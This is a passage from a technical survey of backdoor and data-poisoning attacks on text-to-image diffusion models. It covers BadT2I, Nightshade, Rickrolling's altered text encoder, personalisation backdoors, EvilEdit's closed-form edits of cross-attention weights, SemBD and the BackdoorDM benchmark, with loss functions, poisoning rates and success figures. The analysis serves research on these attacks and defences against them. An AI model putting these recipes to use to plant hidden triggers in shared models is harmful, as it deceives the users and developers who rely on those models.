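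Yet they state in their introduction that "traditional data poisoning does not work with diffusion models", on the grounds that these models learn the score of a distribution instead of the distribution itself. This is true of triggers in the starting noise but not of triggers in captions, as their own caption loss shows. Their reason is also weak, because changing the pictures paired with a caption changes the score the model learns for that caption.

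### Similar captions

The argument so far assumes that the network fits its training data perfectly. A real network shares its parameters among captions, so it may learn a rare pairing only partly or produce the target for similar captions too.

Chou and colleagues measured how much this resemblance matters. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a LoRA, keeping the text encoder frozen, on captioned celebrity portraits and on 833 captioned Pokémon pictures. Each clean image-caption pair had a triggered counterpart that led to the target, so half of the examples were poisoned, compared with 1 in 100 in the worked example. For each of ten triggers, they compared the encoder's output for captions with and without it.

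The nonsense word "mignneko" changed the encoder's output a lot on both datasets and worked well as a trigger on both. The word "anonymous" worked on the portrait descriptions, where it changed the output a lot, but did badly on the Pokémon captions, where it changed the output only slightly. When the encoder's outputs for clean and triggered captions were very similar, the model produced the target about equally often for both. The denoiser receives only the encoder's vectors, so it has little basis for treating two captions differently if their vectors are nearly the same.

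### Objects and styles as targets

A trigger can also produce a whole class of pictures. In *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning*, Zhai, Dong and colleagues (2023) present BadT2I, whose trigger can put a fixed patch in the upper left of the picture, replace one object with another, or impose a style. They used an invisible text character as the trigger and Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the model. Although the title mentions only data poisoning, their attacker also controls the training program.

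For the patch, the backdoor loss is ordinary noise prediction on patched pictures with triggered captions. For objects and styles, Zhai and colleagues use a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. To turn dogs into cats, they minimise

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c_dog+trigger) − ε̂(z_t, t, c_cat)‖²

where z_t is the noisy latent of a cat picture, ε̂ is the frozen model's prediction, and the two captions differ only in the animal and the trigger. The network learns to give a triggered dog caption the score that the original model gives to the matching cat caption. The rest of the caption still counts, so "a dog runs across the field" with the trigger should produce a cat running across a field. This kind of backdoor needs a conditional model, because it copies the score of one condition onto another.

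The second part of the loss preserves clean behaviour. It penalises any difference between the new model and the frozen copy on captions without the trigger:

‖ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε̂(z_t, t, c)‖²

Zhai and colleagues trained a classifier for each type of backdoor to judge whether it had worked. They used FID to measure image quality on captions without the trigger, where the original model scored 12.97.

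| Target | Attack success rate | FID on clean captions |
|---|---|---|
| Patch: landscape photograph | 97.8% | 13.00 |
| Patch: line-drawn face | 88.5% | 13.30 |
| Patch: letter M | 98.8% | 13.44 |
| Dog becomes cat | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike becomes bicycle | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photograph | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour painting | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 64.9% | 13.16 |

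The patches worked best, which fits the argument that a fixed target is easy to learn. None of the backdoors moved the FID by more than half a point, so a user who checked only image quality would be unlikely to notice them. The dog backdoor also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had not appeared in the backdoor training. Shared parameters can therefore extend a backdoor to related words, which helps an attacker.

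Zhai and colleagues also ran the patch attack without the preservation loss. This amounts to ordinary training on altered pairs, so it directly tests whether data alone can plant a caption trigger. Data alone did plant the trigger, and the patch came closer to the intended one as the poisoning rate rose. But the full method reproduced the patch more accurately and had a better FID at every setting they compared.

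Plain poisoning was also less precise. When the trigger was the phrase "I love diffusion", captions containing only some of those words could also produce the patch, whereas a partial trigger would have no effect in the worked example. Zhai and colleagues fixed this by extending the preservation loss to captions with parts of the phrase.

Zhai and colleagues then continued to train a backdoored model on clean pairs, as a user who downloaded it might. After 10,000 steps, the trigger still produced a patch close to the intended one. The clean captions didn't contain the trigger, so they gave the network no direct evidence of what it should produce. When the researchers put the trigger in its original position in some of the clean captions, the backdoor quickly disappeared. This matches the worked example, where clean pairs with the trigger lower the target's share.

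### Changing only the training data

In *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) changed the training data but not the training program. They adapted BadNets, an older attack on image classifiers that stamps a mark on some training pictures and gives them a wrong label. In one experiment on ImageNette, a ten-class picture collection, they stamped a small black-and-white square on 10% of the pictures that did not show garbage trucks and changed the captions of those pictures to "A photo of a garbage truck". They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on this data with the ordinary loss.

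Pan and colleagues call the mark the trigger because in BadNets it is part of the classifier's input. Here the model generates the mark in response to an ordinary caption. Anyone who asks for a garbage truck may get an image with the mark, so the attack has no secret trigger. It still tests whether altered data can change what a model produces for one caption without affecting the others.

In the worked example, if the classes are equal in size, there are 900 other pictures for every 100 genuine garbage trucks, and 90 of those 900 receive the mark and the false caption. Marked pictures therefore make up 90/190, or 47%, of the pictures with the garbage truck caption. Given that caption, a perfectly fitted model would produce marked pictures of other objects 47% of the time and normal garbage trucks otherwise. It would never produce a marked garbage truck, because the training data contains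 none.

Pan and colleagues generated 1,000 images with the caption at a guidance scale of 5. Of these, 54% were marked pictures of the wrong object, 26.1% were normal garbage trucks, and 19.4% were garbage trucks with the mark, a combination that never occurred in the network's training data. In total, 73.4% of the images were marked, instead of 47%.

The table compares the predicted and measured shares of marked pictures at two poisoning rates. The predictions use Pan and colleagues' formula and assume that the ImageNette classes are equal in size. Caltech15 has 3,000 pictures in 15 equal classes, and the caption there was for binoculars.

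| Dataset and poisoning rate | Predicted share with mark | Mark, wrong object | Mark, right object | Total with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

In every row, the mark appears more often than its share of the training data. Part of the excess may come from guidance, which amplifies the effect of a caption. Pan and colleagues found more marked images at higher guidance scales, although the poisoning rate mattered more. On ImageNette, most of the marked images showed the right object at a poisoning rate of 1%, but the wrong object at 10%.

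They also tested the two changes to the data separately. When they gave unmarked pictures false captions, the model generated wrong objects but no marks. When they marked pictures and left the captions correct, the marks appeared in the generated images, but the objects were always right. An attacker who wants to replace the subject of a picture therefore has to make the caption and picture mismatch, at least as the network represents them.

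For other captions, the poisoned models behaved normally, as expected if a model learns a separate conditional distribution for each caption. The FID on ImageNette was 22.88 after poisoning with the black-and-white square, compared with 22.91 for a model trained on clean data.

Pan and colleagues also compared their data-only attack with BadT2I on 500 pictures of cats and dogs, with a patched cat as the target. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 24.8% of images from the data-only attack contained the patch, against 38.4% for BadT2I. At 50%, the figures were 76.0% and 87.6%. BadT2I also had the better FID, about 13 compared with about 15. Controlling the training program makes the attack more effective and preserves image quality better, but altering the data alone achieves much of the same effect.

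### Nightshade: poisoning an ordinary word

Pan and colleagues poisoned a large share of a small dataset. Commercial models train on hundreds of millions of pictures, and even 1% of those would be millions of pictures. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attacker needs far fewer, because they have to outweigh only the clean pictures for one word, as in the worked example.

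Shan and colleagues counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of about 600 million captioned pictures. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions and "fantasy" in 0.04%. Over 92% of the nouns each appear in less than 0.04%, which can still be up to 240,000 pictures. A network also learns about dogs from captions with "puppy" or "wolf", so they counted related words as well. With these included, over 92% of the nouns were each linked to less than 0.2% of the pictures.

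Their first attack mislabels pictures, for instance by giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. They trained a model from scratch on a million image-caption pairs. Each of the 121 words they attacked had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures. When they added 500 mislabelled pictures, an automatic classifier judged 77% of the images generated for the attacked word to be wrong, and human raters judged 82% to be wrong. With 1,000, the figures were 92% and 98%.

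These rates are much higher than the share of poisoned pictures, which is only 18% (500 out of 2,760). Some of the gap arises because the count of clean pictures includes those for related words as well as the attacked word. The success rate also counts as a success any image that doesn't show the right subject, including a failed one. Shan and colleagues also suggest that clean pictures of dogs vary in pose, background and style, so their effects on the network partly cancel out, while poisoned pictures that all show a similar cat reinforce each other. A perfectly fitted model would weigh every pair equally, but a real network may not do so during training.

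Models that had already seen many more pictures were also vulnerable. Shan and colleagues continued training Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd on 100,000 new image-caption pairs. The three models had learned each word from an average of 986,000 related pictures, yet 750 mislabelled pictures were enough for a success rate of 85%. The attack worked because the new data contained few clean examples of the targeted word. If "dog" appears in 0.1% of the new captions, as it does in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of the new pairs show clean dogs, and the poisoned pictures outnumber them.

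Nightshade itself refines the attack by using correct captions. It makes small changes to a picture of a dog so that people still see a dog, but the features the model extracts resemble those of a cat. A reviewer who compares the picture with its caption finds nothing wrong. About 50 such pictures gave a success rate of 70–80%, and 200 gave more than 84%. In the model trained from scratch, the number needed for a 90% success rate rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures related to the word, and was about 2% of that number on average.

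Shan and colleagues propose Nightshade as a way for artists to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. It attacks everyday words, so it has no secret trigger. Anyone who asks for a dog may get a cat, and the model's developer can find the fault by making the same request. A backdoor triggered by a made-up word stays hidden because nobody types that word by chance. Nightshade also affects related concepts. Poisoning "fantasy art" changes images of dragons, and attacking 250 words in SDXL left it unable to produce meaningful images.

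### Silent Branding: the same logo with and without a phrase

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Branding Attack*, removed the link to the caption altogether. They blended a logo into training pictures, for example on a backpack or a shirt, but left the captions unchanged, with no mention of the logo. A model fine-tuned on these pictures may add the logo to any image. This resembles poisoning an unconditional model, since the logo appears without anyone asking for it and how often it appears depends on its share of the whole dataset.

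They also tried versions of the attack tied to the caption. One added the phrase "4K, high quality" to captions, and another put the logo only on pictures of backpacks. The model was SDXL, and the pictures came from a public collection of Midjourney images. The figures below are the share of images in which a detector found the logo.

| Share of training pictures with the logo | No link to the caption | "4K, high quality" | "Backpack" |
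|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | not tested | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | not tested | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | not tested | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | not tested | not tested |
| 100% | 45.0% | not tested | not tested |

Putting the logo on 5% of the pictures and linking it to a phrase in their captions worked as well as putting it on every picture without a linked phrase. As the worked example shows, this is because if the phrase occurs only with logo pictures, every picture captioned with it has the logo, just as when the attacker alters the entire dataset.

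The measured rate rises from 6.5% to 65% across poisoning levels of 1%, 5% and 25%. The logo's share under the phrase cannot explain this rise, because it is 100% at all three levels. The number of poisoned pictures also matters, because a network needs enough examples to learn the link, even when no clean pair contradicts it.

Many people already add "4K, high quality" to their prompts, so the attacker doesn't have to get the phrase into anyone's prompt, as they would with a made-up trigger word. But this means Jang and colleagues' logo also appears to users who may notice and report it.

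## Triggers in the text path: encoder, learned words and cross-attention weights

Caption poisoning changes what the denoiser learns about pictures. An attacker who can alter and republish a finished model can instead change how the caption reaches the denoiser. In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, the caption is processed in three stages. A dictionary assigns a stored vector to each token. The text encoder turns these vectors into 77 new ones that also depend on the surrounding words. The matrices W_K and W_V then turn the new vectors into the keys and values for cross-attention.

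The caption reaches the denoiser only through the cross-attention keys and values. If a triggered caption produces the keys and values of another caption, the denoiser computes the other caption's score at every step, and guidance amplifies it as much as if the user had typed that caption. Researchers have planted backdoors in the text encoder, in learned word embeddings and in the cross-attention weights, using far less data and computing power than training a whole model requires.

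### A text encoder that swaps captions

In *Rickrolling the Artist*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) changed only the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their usual trigger is a character that looks like an ordinary letter but has a different code, such as the Cyrillic "o". In their main example, a caption about a boat on a lake produces a picture of the singer Rick Astley when it contains this letter.

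They start with two copies of the encoder, a frozen one, E, and one that they train, Ẽ. Write v + t for a caption v with the trigger added, and y for the target caption. The training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

L_backdoor = average of d(E(y), Ẽ(v + t))

L_utility = average of d(E(w), Ẽ(w))

Here w is a clean caption and d is the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when two vectors point in the same direction. The first loss trains the encoder to give every triggered caption the vectors of the target caption, and the second trains it to keep the vectors of clean captions unchanged. Neither loss uses images or the denoiser, so the only data the attacker needs is captions. Planting one backdoor took about 100 seconds on a single graphics card.

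If Ẽ(v + t) equals E(y), the triggered caption and the target caption give the same conditional score. They also give the same image if the starting noise is the same and the sampler adds no fresh noise. The attack can therefore produce only images that the denoiser can already generate, and Struppek and colleagues note that it fails for concepts the model can't generate. Caption poisoning doesn't have this limit, because the denoiser trains on the poisoned images, which can contain new concepts.

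A second version of the attack keeps the scene the same but lets the attacker control its style or add a detail. The target caption is the original caption with the triggered word replaced by an attribute, such as "black and white photo".

Struppek and colleagues give no attack success rate because they consider success hard to judge as a yes or no. One of their measures compares the vectors of different triggered captions, which are much more alike than those of the same captions without the trigger if the attack works. They also used an unaltered CLIP model to compare images generated from triggered captions with the target caption. With 32 backdoors in one encoder, the images still matched their targets, although the vector measures weakened as the number of whole-caption backdoors grew. Some captions needed more than one replaced letter to remove all traces of the original subject, and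 attribute backdoors sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities.

Increasing the number of poisoned captions in training had no noticeable effect on clean behaviour, measured by FID on 10,000 captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The altered encoder was also tested by pairing it with CLIP's original image encoder to classify photographs. The unaltered pair classifies 69.8% correctly, and even many whole-caption backdoors lowered this accuracy only slightly.

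The altered encoder can affect any program that uses it, not only image generators. When Struppek and colleagues put an encoder with 32 backdoors into an image search program, the same query with different trigger characters retrieved pictures close to each trigger's target.

### Personalisation with the wrong pictures

Personalisation lets a user supply a few photographs to attach a word to something the model has never seen, such as their own dog. Textual inversion adds a new token to the vocabulary and trains only its embedding. DreamBooth uses tokens already in the vocabulary and trains the denoiser instead. Both minimise the usual noise-prediction error.

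This loss does not measure whether the word suits the pictures. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used personalisation to create a backdoor by supplying pictures of the wrong thing. In one example, they paired the phrase "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up word, with pictures of a pink backpack. The computation is the same as for an honest user. The result is more specific than BadT2I's object swaps, which turn a dog into a cat, but not a particular one, because personalisation reproduces one particular object.

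Textual inversion and DreamBooth were both tested on Stable Diffusion with four to six pictures of each object. The triggers were "[V] car" and "[V] fridge", and the targets were a backpack, a can, a clock, a bowl of berries and a dog. For each combination of trigger and target, 100 images were generated, and CLIP classified each one as closer to the target or to the object named in the trigger. Success rates were 99–100% for textual inversion and 44–100% for DreamBooth.

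Huang and colleagues compare an overall 99.3% for textual inversion with 69.4% for BadT2I. The BadT2I figure equals the average of Zhai and colleagues' two object results, which were measured with different targets and a different classifier, so the comparison is weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

Another experiment varied how many of six pictures showed the target dog, with the rest showing the object that the phrase names. A conditional model that fitted its data perfectly would produce the dog in the same proportion as it appeared in those six pictures.

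| Dog pictures out of 6 | Dog's share of the pictures | Textual inversion, "[V] car" | Textual inversion, "[V] fridge" | DreamBooth, "[V] car" | DreamBooth, "[V] fridge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% | 49% | 0% | 60% |
| 4 | 67% | 73% | 77% | 3% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 98% | 99% | 15% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 77% | 100% |

The measured success rates rise much more abruptly than the dog's share of the pictures. The attack almost never worked when two of the six pictures showed the dog. When five did, it nearly always worked in three of the four versions, the exception being DreamBooth with "[V] car". Huang and colleagues attribute DreamBooth's lower success to a conflict between the meaning the denoiser already knows for a word in the phrase and the different meaning that training pulls the phrase towards. The conflict evidently depends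 on the word, because the attack succeeded easily with "fridge" but not with "car".

The two methods also differ in clean behaviour. Textual inversion leaves every existing parameter unchanged, so a caption without the new token should produce the same image as before. In the tests, for each of seven everyday objects, CLIP recognised the requested object in at least 99% of images on average. DreamBooth changes parameters used for every caption, and anyone using the attacked model would notice the damage within a few minutes. On average, only 9% of its images for "a photo of backpack" showed a backpack, and 43% of its images for "dog" showed a dog. FID, measured here against images from the clean model, rose from 8.9 to 74.8 for dogs.

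A trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Huang and colleagues added "beautiful car" to the dictionary as a single new entry and tied it to pictures of a dog. The phrase then produced the dog, while "beautiful" and "car" kept their ordinary meanings when used separately. When they used DreamBooth with the same phrase, the individual words were affected too. They consider the extra entry hard to find among tens of thousands of others. This is true for someone who has only the altered model, but the original CLIP dictionary is public, and comparing the altered dictionary with it would reveal the addition.

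### Editing the cross-attention matrices

*EvilEdit: Backdooring text-to-image diffusion models in one second* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses model editing, which directly changes a few of a trained model's parameters. Chen, Jiang and colleagues explain in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) that such edits need no additional training data and that earlier researchers used them to change concepts and styles in image models.

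The cross-attention matrices suit this kind of edit because they are linear. A caption vector c becomes a key W_K·c and a value W_V·c, with nothing else in between. Let W be either matrix, c_tr the trigger's vector and c_ta the target's. The attacker wants a new matrix W′ that gives the trigger the output which the target used to have:

W′·c_tr = W·c_ta

Many matrices satisfy this. The one that changes the entries of W least, measured by the sum of their squared changes, is

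W′ = W + W(c_ta − c_tr)·c_trᵀ/‖c_tr‖²

Multiplying W′ by c_tr confirms this. The fraction becomes 1, so the result is W·c_tr + W(c_ta − c_tr), which equals W·c_ta. The matrix W comes from the model, and the text encoder computes the two vectors from two pieces of text, so computing W′ requires no images, noise or repeated training steps. A text encoder has many nonlinear layers, and no comparable formula gives the parameters that map one caption to another's vectors, so Struppek and colleagues had to train theirs.

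The same formula shows what happens to other words. For any vector c,

W′·c = W·c + W(c_ta − c_tr)·(c_tr·c)/‖c_tr‖²

The change is proportional to the dot product c_tr·c, so a vector at right angles to the trigger's isn't affected, and one that points partly in the same direction moves part of the way.

Suppose each vector has two components and W leaves vectors unchanged. The trigger is (1, 0) and the target is (0, 1). The edited matrix turns (a, b) into (0, a + b), so the trigger becomes (0, 1) and the target stays the same. But a clean word at (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 1.4), losing its first component. An attacker who wants the model to behave normally on clean prompts therefore has to choose a trigger whose vector overlaps little with those of ordinary words, or add conditions that preserve the matrix's outputs for those words.

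The formula is exact for one vector, but the encoder gives the trigger a slightly different vector in each caption because the surrounding words differ. Linearity helps the attacker with this too, since a small difference in the input to W′ can cause only a limited difference in its output.

Two groups reran EvilEdit and the earlier attacks. Chen, Jiang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, used that model and SDXL, each with one object as the target. The FID column comes from Chen, Jiang and colleagues, whose clean model scored 24.49.

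| Attack | Success on SD 1.5, Chen, Jiang and colleagues | FID on clean captions | Success on SD 1.5, Chen, Jeong and colleagues | Success on SDXL, Chen, Jeong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling (text encoder) | 97.6% | 24.81 | 99% | 98% |
| Personalisation | 74.5% | 24.43 | 92% | 6% |
| EvilEdit (cross-attention matrices) | 100% | 24.21 | 100% | 46% |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EvilEdit succeeded every time in both studies without raising the FID. It changed 19.3 million parameters, about 2% of the denoiser. The personalisation figure probably refers to DreamBooth, at least in the second study, because that study lists 860 million changed parameters, the size of the whole denoiser.

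The low rates on SDXL are harder to interpret. Chen, Jeong and colleagues list the same parameter counts for EvilEdit and personalisation on both models, although SDXL's denoiser is three times larger. Either the counts are wrong or the attacks changed only part of SDXL. Either way, the rates of 6% and 46% are weak evidence that SDXL resists these methods, especially since the encoder attack worked on it 98% of the time.

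### How many of Stable Diffusion 3's encoders an attacker needs

Stable Diffusion 3 encodes each caption with three text encoders, so clean encoders may weaken the effect of an altered one. Chen, Jeong and colleagues trained each encoder separately with the two Rickrolling losses and tested all seven combinations with at least one altered encoder on the medium-sized version of the model. The trigger was again a Cyrillic "o".

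They tried four kinds of target: replacing the whole caption, swapping a dog for another object, imposing a style, and changing pointing at an animal into holding, touching or kissing it. They trained classifiers to judge the images for objects and styles, and asked a visual question-answering model a yes-or-no question for whole captions and actions. The table gives the smallest set of encoders that did about as well as all three together.

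| Target | Encoders needed | Share of all encoder parameters | Success with this set | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | OpenAI's CLIP, OpenCLIP and T5 | 100% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Object | OpenCLIP | 12.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Style | OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP | 14.7% | 99.6% | 100% |
| Action | OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP | 14.7% | 76% | 76% |

Replacing the whole caption is the hardest goal for an attacker who can alter only some of the encoders. Altering the two CLIP encoders and leaving T5 clean worked 70% of the time, which makes sense because T5 still supplies vectors for the original scene. A 70% success rate for the attack is still serious for the user, so "needed" here means needed to match the full attack. Altering some pairs that included T5 also worked well.

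The position of the trigger may partly explain why altering one encoder was enough to replace objects. To replace a dog, the researchers put the odd letter into the word "dog" itself. The two clean encoders therefore received a misspelled word, and their output did less to counteract the altered encoder's signal for a cat or banana. If the trigger had been elsewhere in the caption, the clean encoders would have processed "dog" as usual. Chen, Jeong and colleagues didn't test this, so the result may not hold for other triggers.

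They also found that an attacker doesn't need to train the encoders in full. Their method, MELT, freezes the encoders and adds low-rank matrices like those in a LoRA file. It trains between 6.3 and 11.4 million parameters, depending on the target, compared with about 5.6 billion in the three encoders. The attack success rate was 99% for whole captions and objects, 100% for styles and 77% for actions, about the same as with full training. The size of modern text encoders therefore offers little protection, since an attacker can fit the change into a small add-on.

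Leaving T5 out to save memory would not remove the object, style and action backdoors in the table, because they don't use it.

### What happens to clean captions near the target

Apart from the DreamBooth attack, the methods described so far hardly changed clean behaviour in tests. But most of these tests average over captions drawn at random, and very few of those concern the attacker's target. *Tuning Just Enough*, for example, uses 50 captions from MS-COCO to test how well images match their text.

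Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, tested captions close to the target. They applied the attribute version of Rickrolling to Stable Diffusion 1.4, with black-and-white photography as the target style, and then asked for black-and-white pictures without the trigger. The altered model often produced colour pictures instead, so a user who never came across the trigger could still get the wrong picture.

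To measure the effect, they wrote 120 captions that asked for the target style in different words, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 matching captions that did not. For each caption x, they calculated how far its vectors had moved between the clean and the altered encoder:

drift(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_altered(x))

The average drift was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white captions as for the others. The ratio was 3.2 for a backdoor that makes pictures blurry and 1.5 for one that produces a dog.

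The altered encoder also changed the images. Chen and Zhu generated pairs of pictures from the same starting noise, one with the clean encoder and one with the altered encoder, and used a clean CLIP model to score how well each picture matched its caption. Scores fell significantly more for black-and-white captions than for the others (p < 0.001), and in the worst cases they fell by about a third.

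A general test would almost entirely miss this drop. If 1 caption in 200 (an invented share) asked for a black-and-white picture, and the score fell by 0.10 only for those captions, the average over all captions would fall by just 0.0005. The utility loss has the same weakness because it also averages over captions that rarely mention the target. Both findings can therefore be right, since clean behaviour can be nearly unchanged on average but clearly worse near the target.

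Chen and Zhu explain the drift by the competition between the two losses. One pulls many different triggered captions towards the target's vectors, and the other holds clean captions in place. They argue that the target itself then moves little while the captions around it are displaced. For a caption that differs from the target x_0 by a small amount δ, they write the displacement Δf as

Δf(x_0 + δ) ≈ Δf(x_0) + J·δ

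where J is the matrix of derivatives of Δf at x_0. If J is large, captions with nearly the same meaning move by quite different amounts. The measurements agree with this. Around the target style, displacement varied more from one caption to the next than it did elsewhere, and it was concentrated in a few directions. The account explains why nearby captions move, but it doesn't explain why a request for black and white should end in colour.

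The evidence for objects is much weaker. With the dog backdoor, scores for captions about dogs did not fall significantly more than scores for other captions (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu's figures hardly support their description of severe failures among the worst-affected dog captions. At the 5% mark, the score fell by 0.026 for dog captions and 0.023 for the others, and at the 1% mark the other captions did slightly worse.

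They also tested a textual inversion backdoor with the black-and-white style. The scores for clean captions barely changed, whether or not the captions mentioned the style. This is expected, because the attack doesn't alter anything that those captions pass through. The damage seems to come from changing an encoder's shared parameters rather than from the backdoor itself.

### Meanings as triggers

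A filter can search for fixed triggers such as a Cyrillic letter or a made-up word, so some attackers have tried less conspicuous patterns. IBA, an earlier attack on the text encoder, uses a particular sentence structure as its trigger. When Chen, Jiang and colleagues reran it, it succeeded only 66.2% of the time, and the FID on clean captions rose from 24.49 to 48.70.

The trigger in the SemBD attack is a meaning that combines a subject, an action, an object and a scene, such as a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden. Any wording with this meaning should activate the backdoor, including one that uses "kitty" for "cat" and "backyard" for "garden".

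SemBD changes W_K and W_V, like EvilEdit, but by training on several paraphrases of the trigger. For each paraphrase c_tr, the training reduces

‖W′·c_tr − W·c_ta‖²

for both matrices. A second term takes fragments of the trigger captions, c_frag, and keeps their outputs unchanged:

‖W′·c_frag − W·c_frag‖²

This works for wordings the attacker never used because keys and values are linear functions of the caption vectors. If the vectors of two captions differ by at most ε, their keys differ by at most ε·‖W_K‖ and their values by at most ε·‖W_V‖. Paraphrases have similar vectors, so they get similar keys and values. For the same reason, a caption with most of the trigger's meaning can activate the backdoor by accident, and the second term is meant to limit this.

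Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested SemBD with 100 new paraphrases written by a language model, and all of them activated the backdoor on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across five trigger-target pairs, the average success rate was 99.9% on that model and 99.6% on SDXL. The rate stayed above 90% after further training on clean data.

With clean captions, SemBD's FID was 23.83, slightly better than the original model's, so its pictures were as realistic as before. However, they had changed more than under the other two attacks. LPIPS, which compares each picture with the one the original model makes for the same caption and is 0 if they are identical, was 0.33 for SemBD, 0.19 for EvilEdit and 0.18 for Rickrolling.

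The second loss term reduced how often fragments of the trigger accidentally activated the backdoor, from 78% to 3% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 81% to 6% on SDXL. However, these fragments were of the same kind as those used in training. The rates were often higher on complete captions with one or more parts of the scene missing.

| Part missing from the caption | Accidental activation, SD 1.5 | Accidental activation, SDXL |
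|---|---|---|
| Subject | 7.0% | 37.8% |
| Action | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Object | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene | 17.8% | 30.0% |
| Two parts | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Unrelated caption | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On SDXL, more than a third of the captions without the subject still activated the backdoor, so a trigger based on ordinary meaning has a drawback for the attacker. The attacker doesn't have to slip an odd character into the user's caption, because some users will describe the scene on their own. But those users know what they asked for, so they are also the most likely to notice that the picture is wrong.

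## BackdoorDM: nine attacks measured the same way

The success rates in the original attack papers can't show which attack works best. Zhai and colleagues measured success with classifiers they had trained, Huang and colleagues used CLIP, and Struppek and colleagues reported no success rate. The groups also chose different triggers and targets, so a gap between two published rates may come from how the attacks were tested rather than from the attacks themselves.

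Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *BackdoorDM*, implemented nine published attacks in one program. They ran most of the text attacks on the same base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, and had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, answer yes-or-no questions about each generated image. They found the older tests impractical in two ways. Classifiers like Zhai and colleagues' take time to train, and each works for only one target. EvilEdit's success rate was measured with a ready-made image classifier, whose labels are often more specific than the target. For example, it may recognise particular breeds when the attacker only wants a cat.

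More importantly, neither test checks whether the image still matches the rest of the caption. Suppose a user types "a dog on a beach" with a trigger that should turn the dog into a cat. A cat on a beach and a cat in an empty room both count as successes, although the empty room would make the user much more suspicious.

### One formula for caption and noise triggers

To compare the attacks, Lin and colleagues first describe them all with one formula. Let M be the clean model, M̂ the backdoored model, c a caption and ε the starting noise. The attacker tries to minimise

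L = α·L_caption + β·L_noise + γ·L_clean

where each part is a sum of squared differences between images:

L_caption = Σ ‖M̂(c_tr, ε) − π(M(c_tar, ε))‖²

L_noise = Σ ‖M̂(c, ε_tr) − π(M(c, ε_tar))‖²

L_clean = Σ ‖M̂(c, ε) − M(c, ε)‖²

Here c_tr and ε_tr contain the trigger, and c_tar and ε_tar are the caption and noise that the attacker feeds to the clean model to get the target. The function π can alter the clean model's picture using images the attacker supplies, and π can differ between the two losses.

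To turn a dog into a cat, the attacker sets c_tar to "a cat on a beach" and leaves the clean model's picture unaltered. To add a style, the attacker sets c_tar to the original caption with the style added. To add a patch, the attacker uses the original caption as c_tar, and π pastes the patch onto the picture. If the target is one fixed image, π discards the clean model's picture and returns the fixed image.

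An unconditional model has no caption, so α is 0 and the attacker can't reword a caption to describe a target. Lin and colleagues sort targets into five types: fixed images, patches, replaced objects, styles and added objects. They list attacks on conditional models for all five types, but attacks on unconditional models only for fixed images. This fits the idea that a condition gives the attacker more kinds of target as well as another place for the trigger. However, the list covers existing attacks, so it doesn't rule out a noise trigger that produces a style.

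Lin and colleagues propose the added object as a target type, where an extra object should appear in the picture without changing anything the user asked for. They adapted EvilEdit and BadT2I to do this.

The weights α, β and γ set the balance between the trigger's effect and clean behaviour. α and γ are both 0.5 for BadT2I and both 1 for EvilEdit. For Rickrolling, α is 0.1 and γ is 1. These three attacks do not change the starting noise, so β is 0. VillanDiffusion can use either kind of trigger, so any of its three weights can be above 0.

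The formula describes the result each attacker wants in terms of finished images, but each attack minimises a substitute that takes less computation because it avoids generating a complete image at every training step. Rickrolling compares caption vectors, BadT2I compares noise predictions, and EvilEdit compares keys and values. Because these quantities differ, the weights don't show that Rickrolling puts ten times as much emphasis on clean behaviour as BadT2I does.

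### Success, preservation and clean behaviour

Lin and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of triggered images in which GPT-4o finds the target. They also measure a preservation rate, the share of the rest of the prompt that still appears in the image when the trigger is present. For example, if an attack replaces the dog with a cat in "a dog on a beach beside an umbrella", the rest of the prompt is the beach and the umbrella. An image of a cat on a beach with no umbrella preserves half of it.

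GPT-4o also scores the images that the backdoored model makes from clean captions. Lin and colleagues check GPT-4o's scores with an image classifier for the object attacks, and with CLIP, which measures how well triggered images match the target and how well clean images match their captions. They also measure clean behaviour with FID and LPIPS, and record how long each attack takes and how much poisoned data it needs.

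The preservation rate has to be read alongside the success rate. A trigger that did nothing would leave the picture as the user requested, giving the attack a high preservation rate but a success rate of 0%.

### Turning a dog into a cat

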